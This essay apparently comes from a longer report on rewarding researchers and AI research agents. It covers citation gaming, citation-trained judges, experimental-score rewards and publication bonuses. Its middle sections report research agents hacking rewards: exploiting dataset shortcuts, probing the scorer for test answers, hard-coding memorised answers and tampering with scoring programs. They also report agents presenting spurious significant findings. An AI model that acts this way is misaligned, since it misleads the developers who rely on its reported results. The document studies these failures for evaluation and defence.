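Editors and reviewers also have an advantage because authors want their approval. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers research misconduct, reported on a computer scientist who in some years received more citations than Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Reviewers of papers that the researcher handled as an editor had often suggested citing the researcher's work. The researcher categorically denied any coordination or pressure, according to the magazine Horizons. Editors may not need to pressure authors to get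 cited. The Scientist's *Turmoil Erupts at Wiley Journal* concerns an editor whose work appeared in the references of more than half of a journal's papers, with no evidence that the editor had coerced anyone.

Some citations are invisible to readers. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes authors who hide extra references in white text, which software can still read. It also describes "sneaked references", which are not in the article but are added to the record that the publisher sends to Crossref, a registry from which other services take their citation counts.

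It is hard to tell how common all this is. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), on the blog of the publisher MDPI, says that 23% of retractions in 2025 were due to ethical violations involving citations. But retractions depend on what publishers choose to investigate. Some of the retracted articles also cited papers that don't exist, which could be due to careless use of AI rather than an attempt to raise anyone's score.

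Analysts look for unusual citation patterns. One indicator, used in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026), is a researcher's total citations divided by the square of the h-index. This ratio can't fall below 1. An h-index of 5, for example, requires at least five papers with five citations each, or 25 in total. For the researcher with five papers, the three self-citations reduce the ratio from 30/16 (1.9) to 33/25 (1.3). A low ratio means that few citations exceeded those needed for the h-index, which is what deliberate targeting would produce. With only five papers this could easily happen by accident, so a low ratio justifies a closer look but doesn't prove gaming.

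### Defences against citation gaming

Seeber and colleagues recommend excluding self-citations, as do D'Antuono and Ciavarella. This would return the researcher in the example to an h-index of 4, but a friend could supply the same three citations. Self-citations also seem to draw attention to a paper. Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate that each one leads to about one more citation from other people after a year, and about three after five years. Those additional citations would still count if self-citations were excluded.

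Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a self-citation. The stricter definition includes any citation between two papers that share an author, which can penalise researchers for citations their coauthors make. Abramo and colleagues give the example of an Italian researcher whose self-citation rate was 92% by this definition but less than 25% when they counted only citations by that researcher. Almost all of the researcher's papers had the same prolific coauthor, who made many of the other self-citations.

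Seeber and colleagues also suggest reducing the value of repeated citations from the same author. That would make a small citation club less useful, since each member's repeated citations would count for less. Sellers could respond by spreading their citations over more names, which is easy if the authors are invented.

Fire and Guestrin found that average citations vary widely even between branches of genetics. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 12 citations would score 3 where the average is 4, and 0.5 where the average is 24. This is fairer, but fake citations still count. Three would add 0.75 to the score in the first field and 0.125 in the second, so the correction makes cheating more rewarding in fields where people cite less.

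Evaluators can also be stricter about which citations they count. The Eigenfactor, a measure of journals' influence, ignores a journal's citations to itself and gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. A thousand fake papers on ResearchGate would add little under such a rule. The rule offers less protection against manipulation by an editor of a respected journal, or against sneaked references in the records of real articles.

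Databases sometimes drop a whole journal. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reported that Clarivate had delisted four journals from Web of Science that December, including Elsevier's *Journal of Molecular Liquids*. Delisting a journal for manipulation also hurts the honest authors who published there, while dishonest ones can move to another journal. Journals can also hide manipulation by citing each other instead of themselves, as in a 2013 Brazilian case that Peroni and colleagues mention.

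Penalising retractions would make manipulation riskier, but an evaluator would have to impose the penalty, because other researchers may not cite the work any less. According to a study reported by Retraction Watch, "black marks" on published papers do not change how often they are cited. A heavy penalty might also discourage authors from retracting papers with honest mistakes. Punishing whoever receives fake citations is worse, because a rival could plant them. Two researchers who found a network of plagiarised preprints told The Scientist that someone could automate this to discredit a colleague. Subtracting suspicious citations without punishing the person cited is safer, because buying or planting them then achieves nothing.

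An AI agent rewarded for citations could run a citation farm alone by writing papers that cite its earlier ones. Excluding self-citations would prevent this only if the developer treated all copies of the agent, and all models trained from it, as one author. The developer could also calculate the agent's inwardness, the share of its citations that come from the developer's own agents.

### Training an AI on citations

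Waiting years for citations is impractical when training a model, but a developer can train a second model to predict them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers had more citations. They then used its predictions to reward another model, Scientific Thinker, for proposing research ideas.

The judge was trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, about 83% of them from physics. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow field and a similar date, so that the judge couldn't succeed by favouring older papers or popular subjects. Their citation counts had to differ by at least eight, and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but one with 100 and 80 would not. The judge was given the titles, abstracts and dates, and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer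 and 0 for a wrong one.

Tong and colleagues tested each pair twice, swapping the order of the papers, and counted a pair as correct only if the model answered correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Accuracy (%) | 4B, before training | 4B, after | 30B, before training | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
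| Main test | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Peer-review scores | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

The larger judge did slightly better on the main test than GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6%. The judges also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs linked to the same computer scientist, and on pairs with closely matched topics, so they had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular. However, the main test used pairs that differed by at least 32 citations and at least 50%, which are easier than many real choices. The peer-review test compared papers that reviewers had rated very highly with ones they had rated very poorly.

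To train the Thinker, Tong and colleagues gave it the title and abstract of a recent paper that already had many citations, and asked for a follow-up idea in the same format. The Thinker produced eight ideas for each paper, and the 4B judge compared every idea with the other seven. The reward for idea i was its share of wins:

r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} s(o_i, o_j)

Here G is the number of ideas, o_i is idea i, and s is 1 if the judge prefers o_i to o_j and 0 otherwise. An idea that beat five of the other seven earned 5/7, or about 0.71. Since every comparison has one winner, the average reward for a group is always 0.5, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the ideas are getting better.

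Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on whether training had improved the ideas. They preferred the trained model's idea to the untrained model's in 81.5% of cases for the 30B Thinker and 76.5% for the 4B version. The 30B Thinker's ideas also beat those three models' own ideas 54.2% of the time, up from 30.3% before training.

### Ideas written to please the judge

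A model might predict citations well among papers that people wrote for other people, and still be a bad source of reward for ideas that another model wrote to get a high score from it. Tong and colleagues provide good evidence that the judge can predict citations. Their experiments don't test whether the Thinker's ideas would lead to good research, because nobody carried them out. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that important work can be slow to gather citations.

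When a scientist writes in an abstract that a method works, the claim is usually based on an experiment. The judge could therefore learn that confident claims of a general method tend to go with high citations. The Thinker can make the same claim without having a method that works. Training then rewards it for writing abstracts that sound like those of highly cited papers, whether or not its ideas are as good.

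The vote by three other models does little to rule this out. Tong and colleagues showed them only titles and abstracts and asked them the same question as the judge, which paper would have more citations. The majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but that is more evidence about papers that people wrote. If all the models favor the same style of abstract, they will agree even when they are wrong.

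Tong and colleagues also trained a Thinker with a judge that had not been trained on the citation data. Other language models rated its ideas better than the untrained model's in 73.0% of cases, compared with 81.5% for the Thinker that used the citation-trained judge. Measured from the 50% expected of equally good ideas, almost three quarters of the improvement came from training with an ordinary language model as the judge, and learning from citations added the rest.

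To find out whether the ideas are better, someone has to carry them out. Tong and colleagues cite a study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang that compared how ideas from language models and from people turned out in practice. A similar test of the Thinker would compare ideas it generated from the same papers before and after training, chosen at random instead of by the judge's score. Researchers or agents who did not know whether an idea came from before or after training would carry out each one with the same time and computing budget. Other people, who also did not know, would then check whether the results held up and grade how useful they were.

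If the trained Thinker's ideas won 80% of these comparisons, about 20 pairs would usually be enough to show that they were better. If they won 60%, it would take about 200 pairs, or 400 projects. Running that many projects is affordable if an agent can test each idea in 25 minutes, but very expensive if the ideas need a laboratory.

The test should also include people's ideas, to show whether the judge's scores predict results for them as well as for the Thinker's. If the scores predict results only for people's ideas, the judge is useful for sorting papers but unsuitable as a reward. Testing ideas from several stages of training would show when the problem begins, because the judge would keep giving newer ideas higher scores after their results had stopped improving.

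## Rewarding experimental results

A developer can also reward an AI researcher for its experimental results, using a score such as accuracy, speed or error.

### The case for experimental scores

A citation measures what a funder wants only indirectly. A finding has to appear in a paper, and other researchers then have to read the paper and choose to cite it, for reasons that may have little to do with whether the finding is true. An experimental score doesn't depend on these steps. If the developer wants a faster program, running time measures that almost directly.

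Scores also arrive sooner than citations, often within minutes or hours instead of years. Anyone with the code and data can recompute a score. Recounting citations doesn't reveal that some were bought, but the first rerun of an experiment is likely to expose an invented score.

Rewards of this kind can produce work that people use. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had agents write software that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone has recited. The agents kept a change only if it lowered the error score. On recordings the agents had not seen, their programs did at least as well as one that developers had been improving by hand for months, and the best had about a tenth of that program's error. The developers now use the best program in their app instead of their own.

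An experimental score can also reward an idea that experts would have rejected. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, describe a 2016 game played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo made a move so unconventional that some players thought its operator had made a mistake, but the move helped win the game. A reward for playing like an expert would have discouraged it. However, Dharna and colleagues also argue that the same optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

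### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Wen and colleagues gave their agents an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker one, which makes many mistakes. The aim is for the strong model to end up better than the weak one. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

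The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (A − A_weak) / (A_strong − A_weak)

Here A is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, A_weak is the weak model's own accuracy, and A_strong is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means the weak model's mistakes did no harm. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that got the strong model to 75% would have a PGR of 0.75. The formula also magnifies noise, especially when A_strong and A_weak are close. An error of one percentage point in A changes the PGR by 0.05 if they are 20 points apart, and by 0.2 if they are five points apart.

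Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, each with a different starting direction so they would not all settle on the same ideas. They designed methods, trained models and shared their findings. They had no access to the correct labels, but could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method scored 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

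These figures come from unequal efforts. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, and they were tuning existing methods. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods partly from results on the same test data that produced the final score. Results on other data are better evidence of what the agents discovered.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new datasets, where the models had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on what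 the strong model could do before any training, and the strong model was much worse at judging code.

A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues tried only a simple way of eliciting the larger model's knowledge, and they suspect that they did not elicit enough of it. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

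The agents also hacked the reward. Some exploited patterns in the datasets that correlated with the right answers, some picked out lucky training runs, and some used the scorer to learn about the test answers. The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Testing on unfamiliar questions would not have caught them all, because some shortcuts in maths and coding also worked on test questions from other sources or at harder levels.

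Limiting submissions did not solve the problem. A cap of about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work suppressed the hacks, but ten are too few for an agent to make much use of the feedback. With any limit high enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared.

### How repeated tries inflate the best score

Even without hacking, selection bias inflates the best of many scores, and the inflation grows with the number of tries. Suppose an agent tests N equally good methods, and the noise in each score is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The chance that one score is at most z standard deviations above the true value is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all N are is Φ(z)^N. This chance is one half at the median best score, which is 1.50s above the true value with ten methods and 2.46s above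 it with 100. The average best score is slightly higher in both cases.

| Equally good methods tried | Average overstatement of the best score | Best score if the truth is 70% and s is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 1.5s | 71.5% |
| 100 | 2.5s | 72.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 73.2% |

The overstatement grows quickly over the first few tries and more slowly after that. Cutting an agent's tries from 100 to ten only reduces the overstatement from 2.5s to 1.5s, so a cap on submissions is a weak defence against luck as well as against hacking.

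Trying more methods still helps when some really are better than others. When luck accounts for half the variation in scores, only half of the apparent gain is real, but the real part still grows with the number of tries. The top scorer among ten methods is on average 1.1s better than a typical method, and the top scorer among 100 is 1.8s better, where s is the standard deviation of the methods' true quality.

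Luck of this kind could account for the last few hundredths of the 0.97 in the weak-to-strong experiment, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23. If 100 methods were equally good, the noise in PGR would need a standard deviation of about 0.3 for the best of them to gain 0.74 by chance, and that method would then have been unlikely to do so well on maths.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, measured how often a visible score misleads. At the company Weco AI, they had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another, and kept a rewrite only if it did better on data the rewritten agent could not see. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current version on the visible score, so they would have accepted those rewrites if they had used that score instead.

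One of the agents this process produced tried to avoid lucky results by penalising scores far above the median of the leading candidates. The penalty never changed which candidate came first, so it didn't affect the agent's choices. Discounting high scores can make a claim more modest, but making a better choice requires more information. Running every method four times and averaging the results halves the noise but takes four times as much compute. If the developer only needs an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance, one new run of that method is enough, because the noise in the new run didn't affect which method won.

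Luck matters less in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model using thousands of scores. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over that many attempts. A flaw in the scorer still matters, because it raises the reward every time an agent exploits it. Luck becomes a problem again if the developer trains several agents and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Selective reporting by people and by agents

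Scientists can overstate their results in the same way, by running several analyses and reporting the most striking one. Doing this to get a significant result is called p-hacking. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a single planned test of an effect that doesn't exist will come out significant 5% of the time. Somebody who runs 20 independent tests of nonexistent effects has a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

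Every analysis involves choices about which cases to exclude and which variables to include. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a study in which 42 teams of human researchers analysed the same immigration dataset, and their estimates differed according to their ideology. Researchers at Stanford found that AI agents with assigned personas reproduced 72% of the gap between ideologies. In their wider study, which also covered public health, psychology and biology, 78% of the agents' reports satisfied a majority of the human experts who reviewed them. A reader who sees only the final report therefore has little chance of noticing that a different, equally defensible analysis would have given the opposite answer.

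The study of 42 teams shows how much analytical choices can change a result, but not how often people try several analyses and keep the one they like. It therefore gives no human rate of false findings to compare with an agent's.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Each agent reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%. A person would have to run about 15 independent tests and report the best to get a false finding 54% of the time, and about 76 tests to get one 98% of the time. That many analyses might take a person weeks.

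The request encouraged this, much as a journal that publishes only significant results encourages authors to find them. An agent told exactly which test to run would have had fewer analyses to choose from. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which analyses to count.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that would be impossible with people. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data, and if it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks good, it is choosing by results. They define λ as how often the agent picks the analysis when the result is at least as favourable as the original, divided by how often it picks it overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. In data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna picked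 its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. A ratio of 2.42 would turn a reported p-value of 0.03 into 0.07, which is no longer significant.

In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It requires many more runs of the agent and covers only the agent's choices. If a person reads the result and asks the agent to try again, the correction doesn't measure the bias that person's choices add.

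Agents don't always pursue striking results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents did research and wrote papers about it. The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents behave this way.

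### How often research agents hack their rewards

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three prediction tasks to test how often agents take an available shortcut. The first resembles predicting how much customers will spend when the same customers appear in both the training data and the visible test. An agent can do very well on the visible test by looking up each customer's past spending, but this is useless for new customers. In the second, the training data contains near-copies of the test cases. In the third, the labels are random, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to predict. A hidden test without the shortcuts shows whether an improvement is real.

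Seven agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned against such shortcuts. The table gives the percentage of runs with reward hacking.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
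| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All seven | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Without the rule, it is debatable whether looking up a customer's past spending counts as cheating, because the agents were told to improve the visible score. The 54.0% is harder to excuse. Asking agents to assess whether each experiment was valid as they logged it made no difference either.

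The rate was 82.5% on tasks where the same customers (or other entities) appeared in both sets, 72.5% on tasks with near-copies and 16.3% on tasks with coin flips. It also fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think this is because more data makes it easier to do well honestly.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates of hacking on a more realistic task. Agents had ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a particular test, and the rules forbade training it on the test's data. An AI judge checked their work and flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the best overall score, 12 times in 84 runs. It never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hacked 58.3% of its runs in Prasad and colleagues' tasks despite the rule.

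A model therefore doesn't have a single rate of reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task, while Rank and colleagues counted breaches of particular rules, and their judge could have missed some. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found attempts to tamper with the scoring program in about half of ordinary runs. Locking that program stopped the attempts but typically made runs 25 to 31% slower.

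*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, warns against pooling such figures. It recommends that anyone reporting a rate say what counts as a hack and who decides, how many independent runs there were, and whether the agent could inspect the tests or the scoring code. They should also say whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed.

The effect of forbidding hacks also varies. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. Prasad and colleagues also used an explicit rule, so wording alone may not explain the difference. Their tasks always offered an easy shortcut, which an ordinary research task may not. A prohibition is easy to add, but a developer should measure its effect on the actual task before relying on it.

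In an experiment by Askarbekuly and colleagues, AI agents could at first see the answers for the recordings that determined their score. In three runs each, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 memorised answers into its program, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote none. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude's. The researchers then closed the loophole by making four changes at once, including adding a held-out test and telling the agents about it. After that, Codex stopped writing memorised answers into its program and lost its lead on the visible data.

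Although Codex gamed the open score more, its new programs were better at identifying and dividing the verses in recordings that neither agent had seen, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121 for the other agent's. Each agent had only three runs, so this may not hold in general, but it is a reason to fix the scorer before giving up on the agent.

### A line of agents that hacked less

Rewarding scores need not lead to increasing hacking. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents from different stages of their self-improvement process to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. This kind of task had not been used to select the agents. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a model and checked whether the speedup remained.

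A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster by itself but crashed during training or lost more than half of its speedup there. The starting agent hacked 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate fell to 39% for an agent from the middle of the process and 32% for the last one. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years also hacked 39%.

In numbers of combinations, that is a fall from 21 to 15 to 12. The drop from first to last is fairly large, but the final agent had only three fewer than the engineers' agent, which could easily be chance. All the agents came from a single line of descent, and nobody has identified which changes to the code reduced the hacking. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's code that reminds the model that a hidden test will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions.

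The definition also counts honest failures as hacks. A kernel that crashes during training qualifies even if the agent was only careless, so some of the fall in hacks could be due to better engineering. A developer would still value that improvement, but the fall would then be weaker evidence that the agents had become less inclined to exploit a scorer.

The result supports choosing between agents by their scores on data they cannot see, as Srikanth and colleagues did. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewarded a score the agents could see, or trained the language model itself. Their process rewrote only the code around the model.

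There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model exploit loopholes more often. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. This is one pair of models on one test, and the training was not for research. A developer who trains an AI researcher on experimental scores would need to run the same comparison on that agent before and after training.

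## Deciding how strong the reward is, who receives it and when to end it

Even a score that nobody can fake covers only part of a researcher's work. Researchers who put more effort into raising the score have less left for checking results or helping colleagues, and a stronger reward makes this shift larger.

### Rewarding half of the job

Suppose a researcher has ten units of effort to divide between producing results, a, and checking them, b. The value of the work is √(ab), so unchecked results are worth nothing. An even split gives a value of 5, the most that ten units can achieve. The funder can count results but can't see the checking, so it pays for results, and the researcher moves to a 9/1 split. The measure rises by 80%, from 5 to 9, while the value falls to 3. At that split, the researcher would need two-thirds more effort to bring the value back to 5.

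A weaker reward does less damage. Suppose the researcher cares about both the money and the value of the work, and chooses a to maximise √(a(10 − a)) + sa, where s is the reward for each unit of output.

| Reward per unit, s | Output / checking | Change in the measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.20 | 6 / 4 | +20% | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 8 / 2 | +60% | 4.0 |
| 1.33 | 9 / 1 | +80% | 3.0 |

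The smallest reward lowers the value by only 2%, because near the best split the extra output almost makes up for the lost checking. If it also led the researcher to work 5% harder, the value would rise to 5.1. A weak reward can be worth having if people work more in response.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general problem of paying someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. With two tasks, one measured exactly and one not measured at all, the best reward for the measured task is

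α = B₁ − kB₂

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the other task, and k is how much of the other task the worker drops for each extra unit of the measured one. In the example, an extra unit of output or checking is worth 0.5 at the even split, and each extra unit of output replaces one unit of checking. The best reward for output is therefore 0.5 − 0.5, or zero. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, any positive reward should be smaller than the one the formula gives.

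A fixed wage can be best even when the measure is accurate and the worker doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose work is worthless unless some effort goes into a task the customer can't measure. They assume the contractor enjoys working up to a point. On a fixed fee, the contractor will work that much and divide the effort however the customer asks. If the customer adds any reward for the measured task, the contractor puts all the effort into that task, and the work becomes worthless. The researcher in the example stops at 9/1 only because they also care about the value of the work.

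The result assumes that the tasks compete for effort. If producing results made checking easier, k would be negative. With k = −0.5, the best reward in the example would rise from zero to 0.75. The case for a fixed wage also weakens when the employer can monitor quality. Manufacturers that pay by the piece, for example, often inspect the work carefully.

Another option is to divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to the other. A laboratory could reward one group for its output and pay another group a salary to check that output, provided the checking doesn't require knowledge that only the first group has.

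### The strength of an agent's reward

An AI agent with ten hours of computing also has to choose between running more experiments and checking the ones it has run, so the same argument applies. But reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a salary. If every attempt earns the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce, and the agent keeps checking its experiments as much as it did before.

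Making the reward smaller may not weaken the incentive either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that under GRPO, a common training method, each attempt changes the model in proportion to its normalised advantage. This is the attempt's reward minus the average for its group of attempts, divided by the spread of rewards within the group. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 10, 20 and 30. A developer who wants a weaker incentive has to give the score less weight relative to other parts of the reward, or train on it for less time.

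It is easier to split research and checking between agents than between people, because the checking agent can receive all of the first agent's code and logs. The developer should not reward both agents for the same score, or the checking agent will have a reason to approve anything that raises it.

### Cash for papers

Some countries have paid scientists for each paper they publish in a recognised journal. For *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 documents from 100 Chinese universities and found rewards of $30 to $165,000 per paper. The average reward had been rising for ten years. The documents describe what the universities offered, so they can't show how scientists responded.

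In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) tested whether incentives to publish affected submissions to the journal *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009. Eleven of the countries introduced new incentives in that period. China, Korea and Turkey paid cash bonuses, Germany let universities link professors' salaries to performance, and Spain made publications an important part of promotion decisions. The other six gave money to institutions. The estimates below control for differences between countries, the year and spending on university research.

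| Type of incentive | Change in submissions | Change in published papers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | +46% | −2% (not significant) |
| Money for institutions | +24% | +21% (not significant) |
| Salary and promotion | +12% | +34% |

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) summarises the result as more submissions and no effect on publication success. That describes the averages reasonably well, but the estimate for published papers is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 46% to a rise of about 78%. Acceptance rates fell by 32% in countries with bonuses, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once Franzoni and colleagues accounted for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors.

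*Science* also published about 800 papers a year throughout the period, while submissions rose from 7,895 to 12,564 a year. More submissions could therefore only change whose papers were accepted. Even if bonuses had improved research in every country, *Science* would have published about the same number of papers.

The rise in submissions is easier to explain. Korea's science ministry paid about $3,000 for a paper in a journal such as *Science*. With a 5% chance of acceptance, submitting a finished paper was worth $150 on average, and the author risked little more than some time and a delay in publishing elsewhere. Doing better research would have taken years. A bonus encourages people to do whatever improves their chance of getting it with the least effort, which here meant sending papers to a more ambitious journal.

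Salary and promotion did better, but this result rests on only two countries. The link between career incentives and submissions disappeared when Franzoni and colleagues measured the size of a country's science by its total publications instead of its research spending, while the links with cash bonuses and institutional money remained. They also caution that they could not test for causality or tell whether more scientists were submitting or the same ones were submitting more often.

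Measuring the effect of Turkey's bonuses for published papers requires knowing when the bonuses began. Franzoni and colleagues date the policy to 2008, when a paper in a top-ranked science journal earned about $800 and one in a bottom-ranked journal about $130. Yaşar Tonta, a Turkish information scientist, later evaluated the scheme and dated its start to 1993. If Turkish scientists were already receiving bonuses before 2008, comparing the years before and after would miss much of the effect. Tonta used a longer series of papers to look for a change in trend after the payments began, and found no sign that they had increased the number of papers.

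The bonuses were also modest for many Turkish authors, at about 7.5% of salary, compared with 50% or more at some Chinese institutes. Tonta's result is therefore weak evidence about large bonuses, but it suggests that a scheme can pay for many papers that scientists would have written anyway.

### Who receives the reward

A government can give the money to universities instead of paying scientists directly. A reward for a whole department depends much less on luck than a reward for one researcher. If a researcher publishes two papers a year on average, and papers arrive independently, the number typically varies by chance by about 1.4 papers, or 70% of the average. For a department of 100 such researchers, the typical variation is 14 papers out of 200, or 7%.

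Rewarding a group can also protect work that people do together. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that rewarding individual projects is dangerous when people also contribute to a team in ways nobody can measure. For example, a scientist paid for each paper has a reason to stop maintaining the laboratory's shared software. If the department is paid for all its papers instead, it has a reason to make sure that somebody maintains the software.

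However, the government doesn't control how a university passes the incentive on to its researchers. Franzoni and colleagues point out that scientists' reactions to institutional funding depend on how far institutions can create incentives for individuals. Suppose a paper earns a university $1,000. The university might put the money into its general budget, in which case the author would hardly notice. Or it might require four papers for promotion, in which case the fourth paper could decide whether the author is promoted.

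In Norway, many institutions turned publication points into targets for individuals, which may be why output kept growing while the payment for each point fell. Universities could do this easily because the national system had already calculated the points for every author. Once a department head uses points to judge staff, the payment per point is no longer a good measure of the pressure they are under.

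A funder that wants a weak incentive should therefore regulate both how much money depends on the measure and how institutions use it. It could publish only institutional totals, though universities could still count their own researchers' papers. It should also ask researchers what their departments require. Norway's evaluation would have missed much of the incentive if it had looked only at the national budget.

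Developers who use several agents at once face a similar choice between individual and shared rewards. If each agent is rewarded for its own best result, it gains nothing by sharing a useful finding with the others, and may lose if its reward depends on how it compares with them. A shared reward solves this but gives each agent a noisier signal. With nine agents whose contributions vary equally and independently, each accounts for only a ninth of the variation in the team's score. It would take many more training attempts to identify which agent's behaviour had helped.

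### Ending a reward for people

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop rewarding individuals and departments directly for papers in the Science Citation Index. They wanted universities to stop treating such papers as the main sign of scientific merit. Denmark ended its version of the Norwegian indicator in 2021, and Norway later removed publication points when it simplified its own funding formula.

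The effects of these decisions are hard to measure. If a project takes two years to reach publication, most papers that appeared in 2021 began under the old rules. In China, the change also came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted research and created a new subject for thousands of papers. A university that stopped paying bonuses could still require papers for promotion, so the incentive to publish may have weakened less than one would expect from the rule alone.

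Denmark and Norway offer a better comparison because they had similar indicators and ended them at different times. If the Danish indicator had been raising output, Danish publications should have fallen behind Norwegian ones a few years after 2021. Researchers would have to account for changes in research spending and find out which Danish universities had used the points internally, since the effect should be largest there.

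Universities that benefit from a reward may also try to keep it, as Australian universities did when the government proposed dropping publications from its formula in 1999. A funder can make this less likely by setting an end date at the start and requiring a new decision to continue. It should collect data for several years before the reward begins and after it ends.

An employer can change how it pays people within a year, but the staff whom the old pay scheme helped to select may stay for decades. A university that has spent ten years promoting its most prolific authors will have many of them on its committees, where they may value the same things in others.

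### Ending a reward for a trained agent

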